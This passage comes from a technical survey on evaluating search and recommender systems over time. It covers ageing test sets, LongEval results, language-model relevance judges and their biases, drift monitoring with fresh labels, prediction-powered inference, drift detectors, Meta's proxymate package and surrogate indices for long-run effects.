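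Offline tests are usually defended as an inexpensive first filter. Sun quotes a standard handbook, which describes their goal as to "filter out inappropriate approaches" so that only a few algorithms need a test with live users. This defence is reasonable in general, but it depends on which mistakes the filter makes. A bad algorithm that gets through only adds one more A/B test, whereas a good one that is rejected never reaches users, so nobody discovers the mistake. Unlabelled documents and missing exposure cause wrongful rejections, most often of the systems that differ most from the old one. A team can therefore trust an old test set to catch a broken system, but should be slow to reject an unusual system because it scores poorly on that set.

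### Retraining and what a model retains

Companies retrain their models often, so a test of last year's model may say little about this year's. *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* proposes a protocol for this problem. It divides a dataset into an earlier and a later period, picks half of the items in the later period at random and gives them new identities, so that the algorithm treats them as items it has never seen. One model learns from the earlier period only. A second, retrained model learns from both. Each then faces test data from both periods:

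stability = 1 − (old model's score on earlier test − retrained model's score on earlier test)

plasticity = retrained model's score on later test − old model's score on later test

Stability measures how much of the old patterns the retrained model keeps, and plasticity measures how much it gains on the new ones. The researchers tried this on five-star book reviews from 1,488 Goodreads users, with 2013 as the earlier period and 2014 as the later one. The score was the share of users whose held-out book appeared among 20 recommendations.

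| Algorithm | Stability | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (recommends what similar users liked) | 1.038 | 0.180 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.989 | 0.283 |
| Neural network | 1.008 | 0.276 |

Retraining helped the nearest-neighbour method find the right 2014 book for an extra 18% of users, compared with about 28% for the other two. This fits the researchers' suggestion that this method memorises past choices and adapts less. The evidence for a general trade-off is thin, because it rests on three algorithms and one dataset, and the gap in stability between the last two is about 28 users.

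Two algorithms scored above 1, so retraining on 2014 data improved their results for 2013. The researchers had expected new data to interfere with old patterns. They acknowledge that the retrained model was trained on events from after the 2013 test, which may bias the stability score. The artificial change also represents a new catalogue rather than a change in taste, because the old model cannot recommend items whose IDs did not exist when it was trained.

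The protocol still helps in choosing a test set, because a test set from a single period cannot measure both stability and plasticity. A music service whose listeners return to old favourites may want high stability, while a news site needs plasticity.

### Search systems at successive dates

LongEval tests how search systems perform as their training data ages. *LongEval at CLEF 2025* describes a web task in which participants trained their systems on Qwant data from June 2022 to February 2023, then ran them unchanged on six monthly test sets from March to August 2023. Each test set contains that month's queries and documents. The labels come from a click model, which estimates relevance from the results users clicked and those they passed over, so any change in what a click means also affects the labels.

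A relative drop in nDCG between dates may come from harder queries or sparser clicks, which affect every system. The organisers therefore also compare each system with BM25, a long-established formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query:

delta relative improvement = lead over BM25 at first date − lead over BM25 at later date

The table gives nDCG for the top ten results of four entries. The lead is a proportion of BM25's score, and a negative result means the system gained on BM25.

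| Entry | March 2023 | August 2023 | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team RACOON, first run | 0.546 | 0.368 | 33% |
| Baseline that promotes documents with good past labels | 0.529 | 0.374 | 29% |
| Team RISE | 0.487 | 0.381 | 22% |
| BM25 | 0.282 | 0.254 | 10% |

The organisers compared the order of all systems using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.930 between March and May and 0.893 between March and August. Ignoring ties, 0.893 means that about 95% of pairs of systems kept their order.

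Yet the top three entries in August had been in the reverse order in March. Tau can still be high because in most pairs one system is clearly better, and some entries are close variants of one another. The RACOON run and the baseline both used labels from earlier months, which probably helped them most while those months were recent. The March results would have been good enough for discarding weak systems, but a team using them to choose among these three would have picked the one that came third in August.

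The ranking of systems was much less stable in the scientific task, where tau between late 2024 and January 2025 was 0.500. The team that reordered CORE's results led at first with 0.161, while the eventual winner scored 0.102. In January the winner scored 0.292 and the early leader 0.220. Some of this reversal may be chance, because the first test had only 99 queries. Tau rose only to 0.587 after the organisers adjusted each query's scores for how well all systems did on it.

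The 2026 edition of LongEval, which is hosted by the CLEF conference, was devoted to scholarly search. *Submitted and Diagnostic Analysis of Full-Text Temporal Retrieval for LongEval-Sci* (Wu and Yang, 2026) gives official scores for seven runs at three dates, and four of the runs show the pattern.

| Run | March–May 2025 | June–August | September–November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text, with publication dates | 0.285 | 0.267 | 0.180 |
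| Full text | 0.275 | 0.239 | 0.153 |
| BM25 on titles and abstracts | 0.270 | 0.236 | 0.140 |
| Neural search on titles and abstracts | 0.228 | 0.189 | 0.125 |

BM25 lost 48% of its score, but the seven runs ranked in the same order at every date. The run that used publication dates increased its lead over BM25 from 5.6% to 28.6%, a delta relative improvement of −0.23. Five of the seven runs are variants of Wu and Yang's own system, so the result is weak evidence of whether competing teams' systems would also keep their order.

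Wu and Yang also found that, in the spring training data, every document labelled relevant and with a known date had appeared before March 2025. Any paper published later could only push the labelled ones down the list. The labels don't show whether the newer papers were all irrelevant or had not yet had time to collect clicks.

### Labels written by language models

Test sets go out of date mainly because human labels are expensive. A language model can label a new pool in hours. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) compared one such judge, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with human assessors at TREC, a long-running American series of search evaluations. Agreement was only moderate. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was between 0.42 and 0.50 across five yearly collections.

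The same labels ranked the competing search systems in nearly the same order as the human labels did. Tau was 0.85 to 0.95 for a metric that uses up to 100 results per query, and 0.77 to 0.87 for one that depends only on the position of the first relevant result. Errors on single documents partly cancel out when averaged, as they do with clicks. *TRUE* (2025) found similar limits, with kappa ranging from about 0.20 to 0.45 and rising when the researchers merged grades of relevance. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) cites work in which model labels preserved the order of systems by nDCG but not by the share of relevant documents in the top ten. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) reports that agreement also depends heavily on how the prompt describes what the searcher wants.

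*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models as relevance judges on two TREC collections. When the models had to choose between relevant and irrelevant, they rated 19–45% of passages too high and only 2–11% too low. Shortening a passage without changing its meaning lowered its label. The models gave their answers an average probability of over 95% even when they were wrong, so a team cannot find doubtful labels by looking for low confidence. Stronger models may make fewer mistakes, but a team would have to check this on its own queries.

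Generous labels can bias a comparison of rankers when the judge is related to one of them. Meng and colleagues turned eight ranking models into judges and had each judge score all eight rankers. The judges rated their own ranker highest, followed by others from the same family. A company that adopts a language model for ranking could therefore see its offline score rise partly because a related model writes the labels. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) notes that researchers have barely measured the size of such biases.

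Producers and competitors can also exploit an automatic judge. *Judging the Judges* (2025) reviews work showing that a document is more likely to pass as relevant if it contains the word "relevant", or if it repeats the query amid random words. At TREC in 2024, one entry built with the same kind of labelling as the judge scored consistently higher under automatic labels than under human ones. Web publishers do not see a company's private labels, but pages stuffed with query words are already common, and if a judge overrates those pages, a ranker that promotes them would score higher.

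The strongest case for model labels is that they can extend human labels at low cost. *RAGEAR* (2026), which describes a system for recommending university courses, first collected 120 assessments from 20 people. It used the model on all 152 queries only after the model's labels agreed closely with those assessments. The purpose was to compare ranking methods, not to replace a study with students. However, Yu and colleagues cite a TREC 2024 comparison in which adding human review brought little benefit when the goal was to rank systems.

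Because correcting random errors adds little, human labels are more useful for checking whether the judge's errors favour one system. Suppose two systems each return five irrelevant documents in the top ten, and the judge wrongly accepts 20% of those from the old system and 35% of those from the new one. The new system then appears to return 0.75 more relevant documents per query, although it is no better. To detect this, a team needs human labels for a random sample of documents from each system, including some that only one system returned.

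### Decisions for the next test set

Training on all data before a chosen calendar date and testing on the data after it prevents leakage. Verachtert and colleagues use a second, earlier date for tuning, so that the final test period does not affect the choice of settings. A single test period may be unusual, such as the weeks before Christmas, so repeating the test with several dates is safer.

Teams should update relevance labels whenever they add a new kind of system to the comparison. Assessors should label the unlabelled results near the top of every system's list. They should also relabel some old documents, since a page about visa rules can become less relevant even if its text stays the same. If a language model writes the labels, the team should record its version and prompt, and the model should come from a different family than the rankers it judges. When the team replaces the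 model, the old and new versions should label the same documents so that the team can tell differences in labelling from changes in search quality.

Bing found that using a fresh query set every day made scores too noisy to report. A compromise is to replace only some of the queries at a time. For example, a team with 1,000 queries could replace 250 each quarter and keep the other 750. If an unchanged system's score is steady on the kept queries but lower on the new ones than on those they replaced, users' queries have probably become harder. If its score falls on the kept queries, the documents or the labels have changed.

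Finally, a team can plot a score for each date instead of reporting a single average. The chart should include an old system that nobody updates, because a falling score means something different if the old system's score falls too. The number of runs grows quickly, and *Simplified Longitudinal Retrieval Experiments* (2025) mentions a study that needed 45 to test five systems. Scores from different dates are also comparable only if the data is processed consistently. In 2025 LongEval's organisers changed how they merged similar queries, so scores from that edition can't be compared with earlier ones, even for the same months.

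## Monitoring the metric with fresh labels

Relevance labels go out of date because documents and queries change. A live metric such as clickthrough can also go out of date, and a team cannot detect this from the metric's logs alone. The team has to keep collecting new evidence about what the metric is meant to measure and compare it with the metric. This evidence, which practitioners call fresh labels, usually consists of survey answers from users or verdicts from human judges.

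### Why alarms on inputs miss metric drift

Many monitoring tools compare recent inputs, such as the mix of queries or the scores a model assigns, with those of an earlier period and raise an alarm if the two differ. These tools detect changes in P(x), whereas metric drift is a change in P(y|x).

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested such alarms on 590,540 online transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. As with user satisfaction, the true outcome often becomes known only weeks or months later. Solozobov trained a simple model on the first 30 days and used it to score five later 30-day periods, altering the later data in three ways and recording whether the alarms went off. The last column gives the model's F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall.

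| Alteration | Periods with an alarm | F1 in the last period |
|---|---|---|
| None | (baseline) | 0.142 |
| Noise in three input features | 5 of 5 | 0.123 |
| Noise in the inputs and some switched labels | 5 of 5 | 0.041 |
| A growing share of fraud relabelled as legitimate, inputs untouched | 0 of 5 | 0.008 |

The zero in the last row was inevitable because the alarms received exactly the same inputs as in the baseline. The row for noisy inputs shows the opposite error. The alarm went off in the first period even though F1 was 0.179 with the noise and 0.178 without it. The perfect detection rates are also generous, because an alarm counted if the monitoring score differed from its value on unaltered data for the same period, and a real operator would not have that unaltered data.

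Tracking the averages of the metric and the target separately is more informative than tracking inputs alone, but it can also mislead. In the earlier example of a thousand searches, clickthrough was 60% and satisfaction 62%. After a pure population shift they were 40% and 48%, so the gap grew from 2 to 8 points although clicks meant the same as before. To distinguish such a shift from drift, a team needs pairs of metric and target values from the same searches, because only such pairs show how many people were satisfied among those who clicked and among those who did not.

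### What 500 labels can show

Suppose a metric classifies every search as a success or a failure, and reads 0.70 across all traffic. The team asks a random sample of users, right after a search, whether they found what they needed. It gets 500 answers. On those 500 searches the metric reads 0.72, but only 60% of the people say they succeeded. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a statistical method that uses such a sample to correct the figure for all traffic:

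estimate = metric on all traffic + (labels − metric on the labelled sample)

= 0.70 + (0.60 − 0.72) = 0.58

The uncertainty has two parts:

variance = (variance of the metric) / N + (variance of the paired differences) / n

N is the total number of searches and n is the number of labelled ones. With millions of searches, the first part is negligible. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.5 / √500, or about 0.022, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.62.

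In this case the correction doesn't improve precision, because the metric doesn't match the answers closely enough. The plain average of 500 yes-or-no answers has a standard error of 0.0219, against 0.0224 for the corrected estimate. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that multiplies both metric terms by a weight. With a weight of 0.5, the estimate becomes 0.35 + (0.60 − 0.36) = 0.59 and the standard error falls to 0.0197, about the same as a survey of 617 people would give without the correction. The team should choose the weight from earlier data, since choosing it from the same answers can bias the result.

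The gain is larger when the predictions are better. *Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I* (2024) applies PPI to offline test sets, where a language model labels the results for every query and people label the results for some of them. The confidence interval narrows if the model's labels closely match the human labels on the queries that have both.

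The team needs an earlier measurement to tell whether the metric has drifted. The table shows counts for two quarters, invented to fit the example.

| | Last quarter | This quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Metric says success, user satisfied | 292 | 264 |
| Metric says success, user not satisfied | 68 | 96 |
| Metric says failure, user satisfied | 58 | 36 |
| Metric says failure, user not satisfied | 82 | 104 |
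| Labels minus metric | −0.02 | −0.12 |

The gap has changed by 0.10. Each quarter's gap has a variance of 0.25 / 500, or 0.0005, so the standard error of the change is √(0.0005 + 0.0005), or 0.032. The change is about 3.2 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least this large roughly once in 600 comparisons. If the metric was also 0.70 on all traffic last quarter, estimated satisfaction has dropped from 0.68 to 0.58 with no change in the metric.

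The counts also help rule out a simple population shift. The satisfied share fell from 81% to 73% among searches that the metric counts as successes, and from 41% to 26% among those it counts as failures. A change in the mix of counted successes and failures would not have changed either rate.

A team can work out in advance how many labels it needs. To detect a change of a given size with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each quarter requires

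n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / (change)²

For a change of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.5, n is about 1,570. With 500 labels a quarter, the team can reliably detect changes of about 0.09 or more. Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many labels, because the formula divides by the square of the change.

### Following labels as they arrive

A quarterly comparison has to wait for the quarter to end, but a drift detector updates its verdict after every label. According to *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), the Drift Detection Method (DDM), published in 2004, was the first to distinguish a warning level from a drift level. *From XAI to MLOps* (2024) gives its formulas, which lead to this procedure:

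1. After the i-th label, compute the share of errors so far, p, and its standard deviation, s = √(p(1 − p) / i).
2. Remember the values of p and s from the point where their sum was lowest, and call them p_min and s_min.
3. Issue a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2 × s_min.
4. Declare drift when p + s reaches p_min + 3 × s_min, then start again.

For a predictive model, the warning level is when to start storing data for a replacement, and the drift level is when to switch to it. A team monitoring a metric could instead order more labels at the warning level and suspend the metric's use in launch decisions at the drift level.

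The team should run DDM separately on the successes the metric wrongly counts and the ones it misses, because combining them can hide drift. In the example, the metric begins to overcount successes but almost stops missing them, so the two changes nearly cancel. If every disagreement between the metric and the user counts as an error, the error rate rises only from 126 to 132 in 500, and DDM never issues a warning.

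Overcounted successes rise from 68 to 96 in 500, or from 13.6% to 19.2%. If last quarter's labels set the minimum, p_min is 0.136 and s_min is 0.0153, which puts the warning level at 0.167 and the drift level at 0.182. At the new error rate, the detector gives a warning after about 220 more labels and declares drift after about 900, late in the following quarter. A second detector should count satisfied users whom the metric missed. It would catch good abandonment, which raised such cases from 8% to 36% of all searches in the thousand-search example.

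DDM is slow because p averages every label since the last declared drift. *Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams* (2019) notes that DDM can become insensitive over long periods. If the stable period in the example had contained 5,000 labels instead of 500, the warning would have taken about 490 further labels instead of 220.

Adaptive windowing (ADWIN) reduces this problem by discarding old data. It keeps a window of recent values and compares the averages of its older and newer parts. When the difference exceeds a threshold, it drops the older part. Otherwise the window keeps growing. ADWIN can work directly on the signed gap between label and metric, so errors in opposite directions do not hide a change. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) states that ADWIN guarantees a limit on false positives and can handle both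 sudden and gradual drift. To provide this guarantee, the threshold assumes the noisiest possible data, so small changes take longer to detect.

### Keeping false alarms rare

Each additional check adds a chance of a false alarm. A team that runs twelve independent tests on a stable metric, each at the 5% level, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. If it checks twenty stable segments each quarter at the same level, it should expect about one false alarm per quarter. Dividing the 5% among the twenty segments raises the threshold for an alarm from about 2 standard errors to about 3. The change in the worked example would still exceed that threshold.

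Zhang and colleagues' method limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. It first computes an upper bound on the error rate under normal conditions. In each later period, it combines a few true labels with many predicted ones to compute a lower bound on the average error rate over all periods so far. It raises an alarm only when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance chosen by the operator. The guarantee holds even if the predicted labels are poor, but it requires the true labels to be a random sample from each period.

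Averaging over all periods makes late changes hard to detect. If the error rate stays normal for ten months and then rises by 0.10, the running average passes a tolerance of 0.05 only after ten more months, even with unlimited labels. The method therefore suits a newly adopted metric better than one with a long stable history, unless the team restarts the average periodically. Zhang and colleagues tested it on image classification, a language model and telecommunications, not on search or recommendation.

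False alarms from badly set thresholds also cause alert fatigue, in which engineers stop taking alarms seriously. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 15 of which reported problems with alert quality or thresholds. One remedy is to match the threshold to the response. A warning that only leads to 500 extra survey invitations can be sensitive, but an alarm that halts launches should require much stronger evidence.

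### Meta's proxymate

All these calculations assume that the labelled cases represent the rest. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source package from Meta that tests this and other conditions before it corrects a proxy. The package works at four levels and matches each failure to a correction.

| Level | Question | Failure | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representativity | Do the labelled cases resemble the whole population? | Some groups are over- or under-represented | Reweight the labelled cases |
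| Unit | Does the proxy match the outcome case by case? | Constant offset | Subtract the average difference |
| | | Predicted probabilities too high or too low | Recalibrate them |
| | | Cannot tell good cases from bad ones | None; replace the proxy |
| Estimate | Do proxy and outcome give the same overall figure? | Biased figure or misleading confidence interval | PPI |
| Domain | Does the relation hold across periods, countries or experiments? | Consistent distortion | Refit the line that converts proxy into outcome |
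| | | Unpredictable variation | Widen the intervals |

Metric drift is a change between domains if each quarter is treated as a separate domain. Darmon and colleagues consider checks at this level unreliable with fewer than five domains, and they consider estimates of the variation between domains typically stable only with ten or more. A team that collects labels quarterly would need more than a year to reach five domains and two and a half years to reach ten. Comparing two quarters directly can detect a change much sooner, but it cannot show how much the relation normally varies.

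The package also leaves a proxy alone when a correction would do more harm than good. PPI removes bias but adds the sampling error of the labels. Darmon and colleagues prove that it reduces the mean squared error only if

|bias| > (standard deviation of the paired differences) / √n

In the worked example, this quarter's bias of 0.12 is far above the threshold of 0.022, so the corrected metric is the better estimate. Last quarter's bias of 0.02 was just below the threshold, so the uncorrected metric would have been slightly better. Last quarter's labels were still worth collecting, because they provide a baseline for this quarter's bias.

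Meta has used proxymate in six applications. A proxy passed in four, in one case after an adjustment, and no candidate passed in the other two. Darmon and colleagues describe one case of each kind. They altered the published percentages and counts to protect confidential data, but say the relative sizes and conclusions still hold. The figures are useful as illustrations, but outsiders cannot check them.

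The successful proxy concerned customers who do not pay. The true outcome takes at least 60 days to learn, so Meta built a model that predicts it immediately, much as a surrogate index predicts a long-run result. The researchers compared the predicted and true effects for 27 experiment arms from 22 past experiments. The two effects had the same direction in 23 arms. They also matched in size on average, since a line relating true effects to predicted ones had a slope of 0.98. The predicted effects explained 82% of the variation in the true effects. But when the researchers predicted each arm's effect from the other arms, the average error was 0.84, about twice the typical standard error of an arm.

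Meta therefore uses the model to decide whether an effect is positive or negative in about 300 experiments a year, but waits for the true outcome when it needs the effect's exact size. Even the evidence on direction is limited, because with 23 matches in 27, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 96%. The four mismatches matter less if those effects were near zero, where chance alone can reverse the sign.

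The rejected proxies were meant to estimate how many accounts on a messaging platform are scams. Experts had labelled about 42,000 of more than a million accounts, but most of these came from a review queue of already flagged accounts. Of the labelled accounts, 31.9% were scams. Reweighting them to match the whole platform lowered the estimate to 3.0%. The three candidate proxies then turned out to miss most scams: a larger human review found only 17% of them, and two language-model classifiers found 32% and 30%. All three had looked better in the queue because flagged scams are easier to recognise.

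PPI alone would not have solved this problem. Applied to the larger human review, it lowered the estimate from 13.9% to 10.7%, still about three and a half times the reweighted figure. It had learned the proxy's error from the queue and applied it to everyone. The 3.0% is uncertain too, because a few accounts carried much of the weight. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

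If 900 of 1,000 labelled accounts have a weight of 0.1 and the other 100 have a weight of 9.1, the 1,000 labels give only about as much precision as 121 equally weighted labels. When this effective number is too low, the package's advice is to collect labels from the groups the labels cover poorly or to limit the claim to the groups they cover well. A search company would have the same problem if it labelled only the searches that led to complaints.

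Much of the work at Meta went into pairing proxies with outcomes. Teams often had not recorded the proxy in advance, or had kept it in a different system from the outcome and had to work out which records matched. A search team can avoid this by storing the metric's result with every survey answer.

### Two scores for judging a proxy

Other researchers have tried to express the quality of a proxy as a single number. *PROXIMA*, the framework that considers both correlation and direction, uses the formula

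reliability = 0.6 × C + 0.2 × D + 0.2 × (1 − F)

C is the correlation between short-run and long-run effects, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. D is the share of experiments in which both effects go in the same direction. F, the fragility rate, is the share of user segments in which the proxy's effect goes in the opposite direction from the overall long-run effect.

The paper tested the score on the 30 simulated short-video experiments described earlier and on 50 more made from 14 million advertising records. The best proxies scored 0.62 for video and 0.80 for advertising, and led to the same launch decision as the long-run outcome in 97% of the video experiments and all of the advertising ones. A team that launched everything would have done just as well, because the long-run effect was positive in 29 of the 30 video experiments and all 50 advertising ones. Ranking the proxies by correlation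 alone selected the same best proxies.

The formula can also be too lenient. One advertising proxy had a slightly negative correlation with the long-run outcome, about −0.16, yet scored 0.65, more than the best video proxy. It got full credit for direction in a set of experiments where every change helped. A fairer test would include enough harmful changes that a bad proxy would get some directions wrong.

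Solozobov's score measures how far a team can trust its evidence while it waits for outcomes. It combines completeness (the share of decisions with known outcomes), freshness (how recent the latest labels are), reliability (the model's accuracy) and representativeness (how closely current inputs resemble the reference data). If completeness or reliability is too low, the score drops further. When the latest labels are t days old, freshness is e^(−0.02t), which is 0.55 at 30 days and 0.17 at 90.

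Without any added drift, the score fell from 0.52 after 30 days to 0.17 after 150. Most of this decline comes from the formula, because Solozobov chose the rate of decay rather than measuring it. When Solozobov changed only the labels, the score based on true outcomes fell to 0.008. The version that estimated accuracy without labels stayed at 0.294, the same as with no change.

PROXIMA requires past experiments with known long-run outcomes, while Solozobov's score can be computed between batches of labels but mainly indicates how old those labels are. Neither paper tested its score on naturally occurring drift. Solozobov also implemented only three of the seven proposed types of indirect evidence. The other four include customer complaints and outcomes that arrive early. These contain some information about the target, so they might reveal changes that the inputs can't, provided that the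 people who complain or report early are typical and their habits stay the same.

### Segments that averages hide

PROXIMA's fragility rate helps identify groups for whom a proxy fails. It was 13% for the best advertising proxies and 68% for the best video proxies, even though both almost always got the direction of the overall effect right. The measure compares the proxy in each segment with the long-run effect on all users rather than on that segment. It therefore counts a segment as fragile when a change helps users overall but harms that segment, even if the proxy correctly shows the harm. A high rate is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that the proxy is wrong.

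Fresh labels allow a more direct check, but averaging over all searches can hide a change. Suppose half of all searches come from phones and half from computers, and the gap between labels and metric is −0.02 on both. A redesign then moves the gap to −0.12 on phones and +0.08 on computers. The average is still −0.02, so neither a quarterly test nor a drift detector on the combined labels would show the change.

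Detecting a change of 0.10 takes about 390 labels per segment each quarter, or 3,900 for ten segments. A team that can't collect that many can concentrate on segments where it has reason to expect drift, such as searches that now show an AI-written answer. If it surveys these segments more often, it can use the known sampling rates to weight the answers so that they represent the whole population.

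### Who answers the survey

A random sample of invitations does not produce a random sample of answers. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) reports a survey inside a product to which only about 0.6% of the invited users responded. Both the response rate and the answers differed between groups. If a share r of people respond, then

population average − respondents' average = (1 − r) × (non-respondents' average − respondents' average)

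At a response rate of 0.6%, almost the whole difference between people who respond and people who don't becomes bias. Collecting 1,570 answers would also take about 260,000 invitations.

People who don't give ratings may well be less satisfied than those who do. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) trained a model to infer ratings from customer service chat logs and applied it to chats that customers had not rated. It concluded that most of these customers were probably dissatisfied, unlike those who had given ratings. The evidence is indirect, because the model was trained only on rated chats.

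The usual remedy is to give more weight to answers from people who seldom respond. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes how TikTok does this for surveys shown between videos. A model predicts the probability that a user will submit an answer, and each answer gets a weight of 1 divided by that probability. One of the model's most important inputs is how many surveys the user has answered before.

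Suppose two groups of 500 users each receive a survey. In the first group, 80% are satisfied and 10% respond; in the second, 50% are satisfied and 2% respond. Satisfaction among the 60 respondents is 75%, but the true figure for all 1,000 users is 65%. Weighting each answer by the inverse of its group's response rate, 10 for the first group and 50 for the second, gives the correct figure. The weighted estimate would still be too high if satisfied users within each group were more likely to respond, because the weights depend only on what the company knows about its users.

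For monitoring, a constant bias is less harmful than a changing one. If the same kinds of people respond every quarter, the bias largely cancels when the team compares two quarters. Suppose instead that the second group's response rate rises from 2% to 5%, perhaps because the company moved the survey to a more visible place. Unweighted satisfaction then falls from 75% to 70%, although nobody is less satisfied. The team should chart each group's response rate alongside satisfaction, and keep the survey's wording and placement the same.

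Large platforms can collect labels much faster than the worked example assumes. Meta receives thousands of answers a day to its Facebook Reels survey. If the gap there varies as much as in the example, two days of answers would be enough to detect a change of 0.05. Because Meta also trains its ranking on these answers, it would need to keep some of them out of training and occasionally ask a differently worded question to check whether satisfaction has really changed.

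### When the labels drift

Labels are measurements too, so their meaning can change. In the Chatbot Arena votes described earlier, people became harder to please although the models they were judging stayed the same. If search users also became harder to please, the gap between their answers and a click metric would widen even if the pages they clicked were as good as before. Solozobov's last experiment is similarly ambiguous, because the relabelled transactions could represent fraudsters whose behaviour had changed or customers who had stopped reporting fraud.

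When the labels come from judges, re-rating old cases can separate the two explanations. Suppose judges called 70% of 300 recorded search sessions successful last year. If today's judges, with the same instructions and without seeing the old verdicts, call only 66% of the same recordings successful, the standard has probably become stricter by about 4 points. If the success rate for new sessions fell 10 points, about 6 of those points would then be real decline. Users can't repeat the experience of an old search, so for survey answers a team needs a comparison group that still has the old version of the product. If satisfaction falls equally in both groups, the redesign is not the cause.

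A company's own actions can also remove labels, which Naveed and colleagues list among the reasons true outcomes are often missing in deployed systems. If a recommender stops showing videos that a model expects people to dislike, nobody rates those videos, and the model's mistakes about them no longer appear in new data. Showing a small random share of these videos anyway would keep ratings coming in, but some viewers would see videos they dislike.

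### Little evidence from live systems

Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources on monitoring and found few tests of whether it works in practice. Of the 78 that presented an approach or a tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live production. Only two of the 94 covered monitoring for concept drift in the sense of a changing relation between inputs and outcomes. The review covers machine-learning systems in general, and Naveed and colleagues did not assess the quality of the sources, but their findings give little reason to assume that an off-the-shelf tool will detect metric drift.

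Missing outcomes were a common complaint, reported by 15 sources. Eight offered ways to cope with them, mostly proxies. Naveed and colleagues describe how reliable those proxies are as an open problem. They recommend comparing the proxies with labels for a sample of cases, including some that raised no alarm. If a team labels only the cases that raised an alarm, it can count its false alarms but not the problems it missed.

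A search company can test its monitor before relying on it. Naveed and colleagues suggest using past incidents or deliberately introduced faults. If the company has labels from before and after a redesign known to have changed what clicks mean, it can feed them to the detector in their original order and count how many labels after the redesign it takes to raise an alarm. To estimate how often the detector raises false alarms, the company can run it many times on labels from a stable period, shuffling them before each run.

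## Checking short-run metrics against long-run experiments

Fresh labels show whether users are satisfied now, but many target outcomes are months away, such as how many people still use a service six months after a change. Most A/B tests end within two weeks, so teams infer long-run effects from short-run metrics. Only an experiment that runs for months can show whether they inferred correctly. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, August 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop on this problem with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities.

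### The surrogate index and its conditions

A surrogate index predicts a long-run outcome from several short-run metrics. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a job-training programme in California in *The Surrogate Index*. They found that employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than if they had waited to measure the effect directly.

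The analyst first uses past data to fit a model that predicts the long-run outcome Y from the short-run metrics S and facts X known before the experiment, then uses the model to predict Y for every user in the new experiment. The estimated long-run effect is the difference between the two groups' average predictions.

This estimate is correct under two conditions. With T for the version a user received, the first is

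E[Y | T, S, X] = E[Y | S, X]

The condition means that once the analyst knows a user's short-run behaviour and background, knowing which version the user saw does not improve the prediction of the long-run outcome. It fails if the new version affects the long run in a way that S does not measure. For example, an intrusive advert may annoy people without changing how much they do in the first week.

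The condition can also fail when the new version works entirely through S. In an example adapted from Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, a user's early visits equal her keenness U, plus one if she has the new version. Her later visits equal her early visits plus U, because both habit and keenness bring her back. In past data nobody had the new version, so early visits equal U, later visits equal 2U, and the index predicts two later visits for each early one. The new version adds one early visit but doesn't change U, so it adds only one later visit. The index predicts two, twice the true effect. The experts at the workshop expected this kind of bias on most platforms, since people with more free time are more active both now and later.

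The second condition is that the relation between S and Y in the past data still holds in the new experiment. An index can fail this condition just because the past data are too old.

### How a sound experiment gives a wrong answer

One of Chen's simulations isolates this problem. In the historical data, each extra unit of S goes with 0.5 extra units of Y. By the time of the experiment, this has risen to 0.7 units. The new version raises S by 0.3, so its true long-run effect is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, but the old index gives 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

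The experiment assigns users at random, measures the effect on S correctly and satisfies the first condition. Yet the index's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in only 30.9% of simulated experiments, and in only 0.3% when the relation rose to 0.9. This is metric drift with a long-run outcome as the target. Adding users to the experiment makes coverage worse, because the interval narrows around the wrong value.

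A company can cause such drift by acting on the index. Suppose it learns that people active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and starts sending everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer indicates the same interest in the service. Sigerson and colleagues also warn that an index learned from notification tests can mislead when a team applies it to ranking tests, and that it becomes less reliable as the notification tests change.

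In Chen's simulation, the change in the old index still has the correct sign, so a team that is only deciding whether to launch may not be harmed. The error is more serious when a short-run gain turns into a long-run loss, or the reverse.

### How often effects change sign

Most of the experts did not consider reversals a common problem, and they thought published work overstates them because a reversal makes a better story. The absence of significant reversals at Bing, noted earlier, supports this view, as does Google's finding that short-run effects are usually a reasonable guide to at least the direction of long-run ones. In a Pinterest test, notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run, so the effect shrank considerably but did not reverse.

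Effects often grow or shrink over time. In an advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, some effects were more than twice as large after a year as after two months. The experts also reported that a ranking change takes around a month to reach half of its long-run effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its final level exponentially, a one-week test would show only about 15% of it, and a two-week test about 28%. A team could reject a useful change because its early effect was too small to detect.

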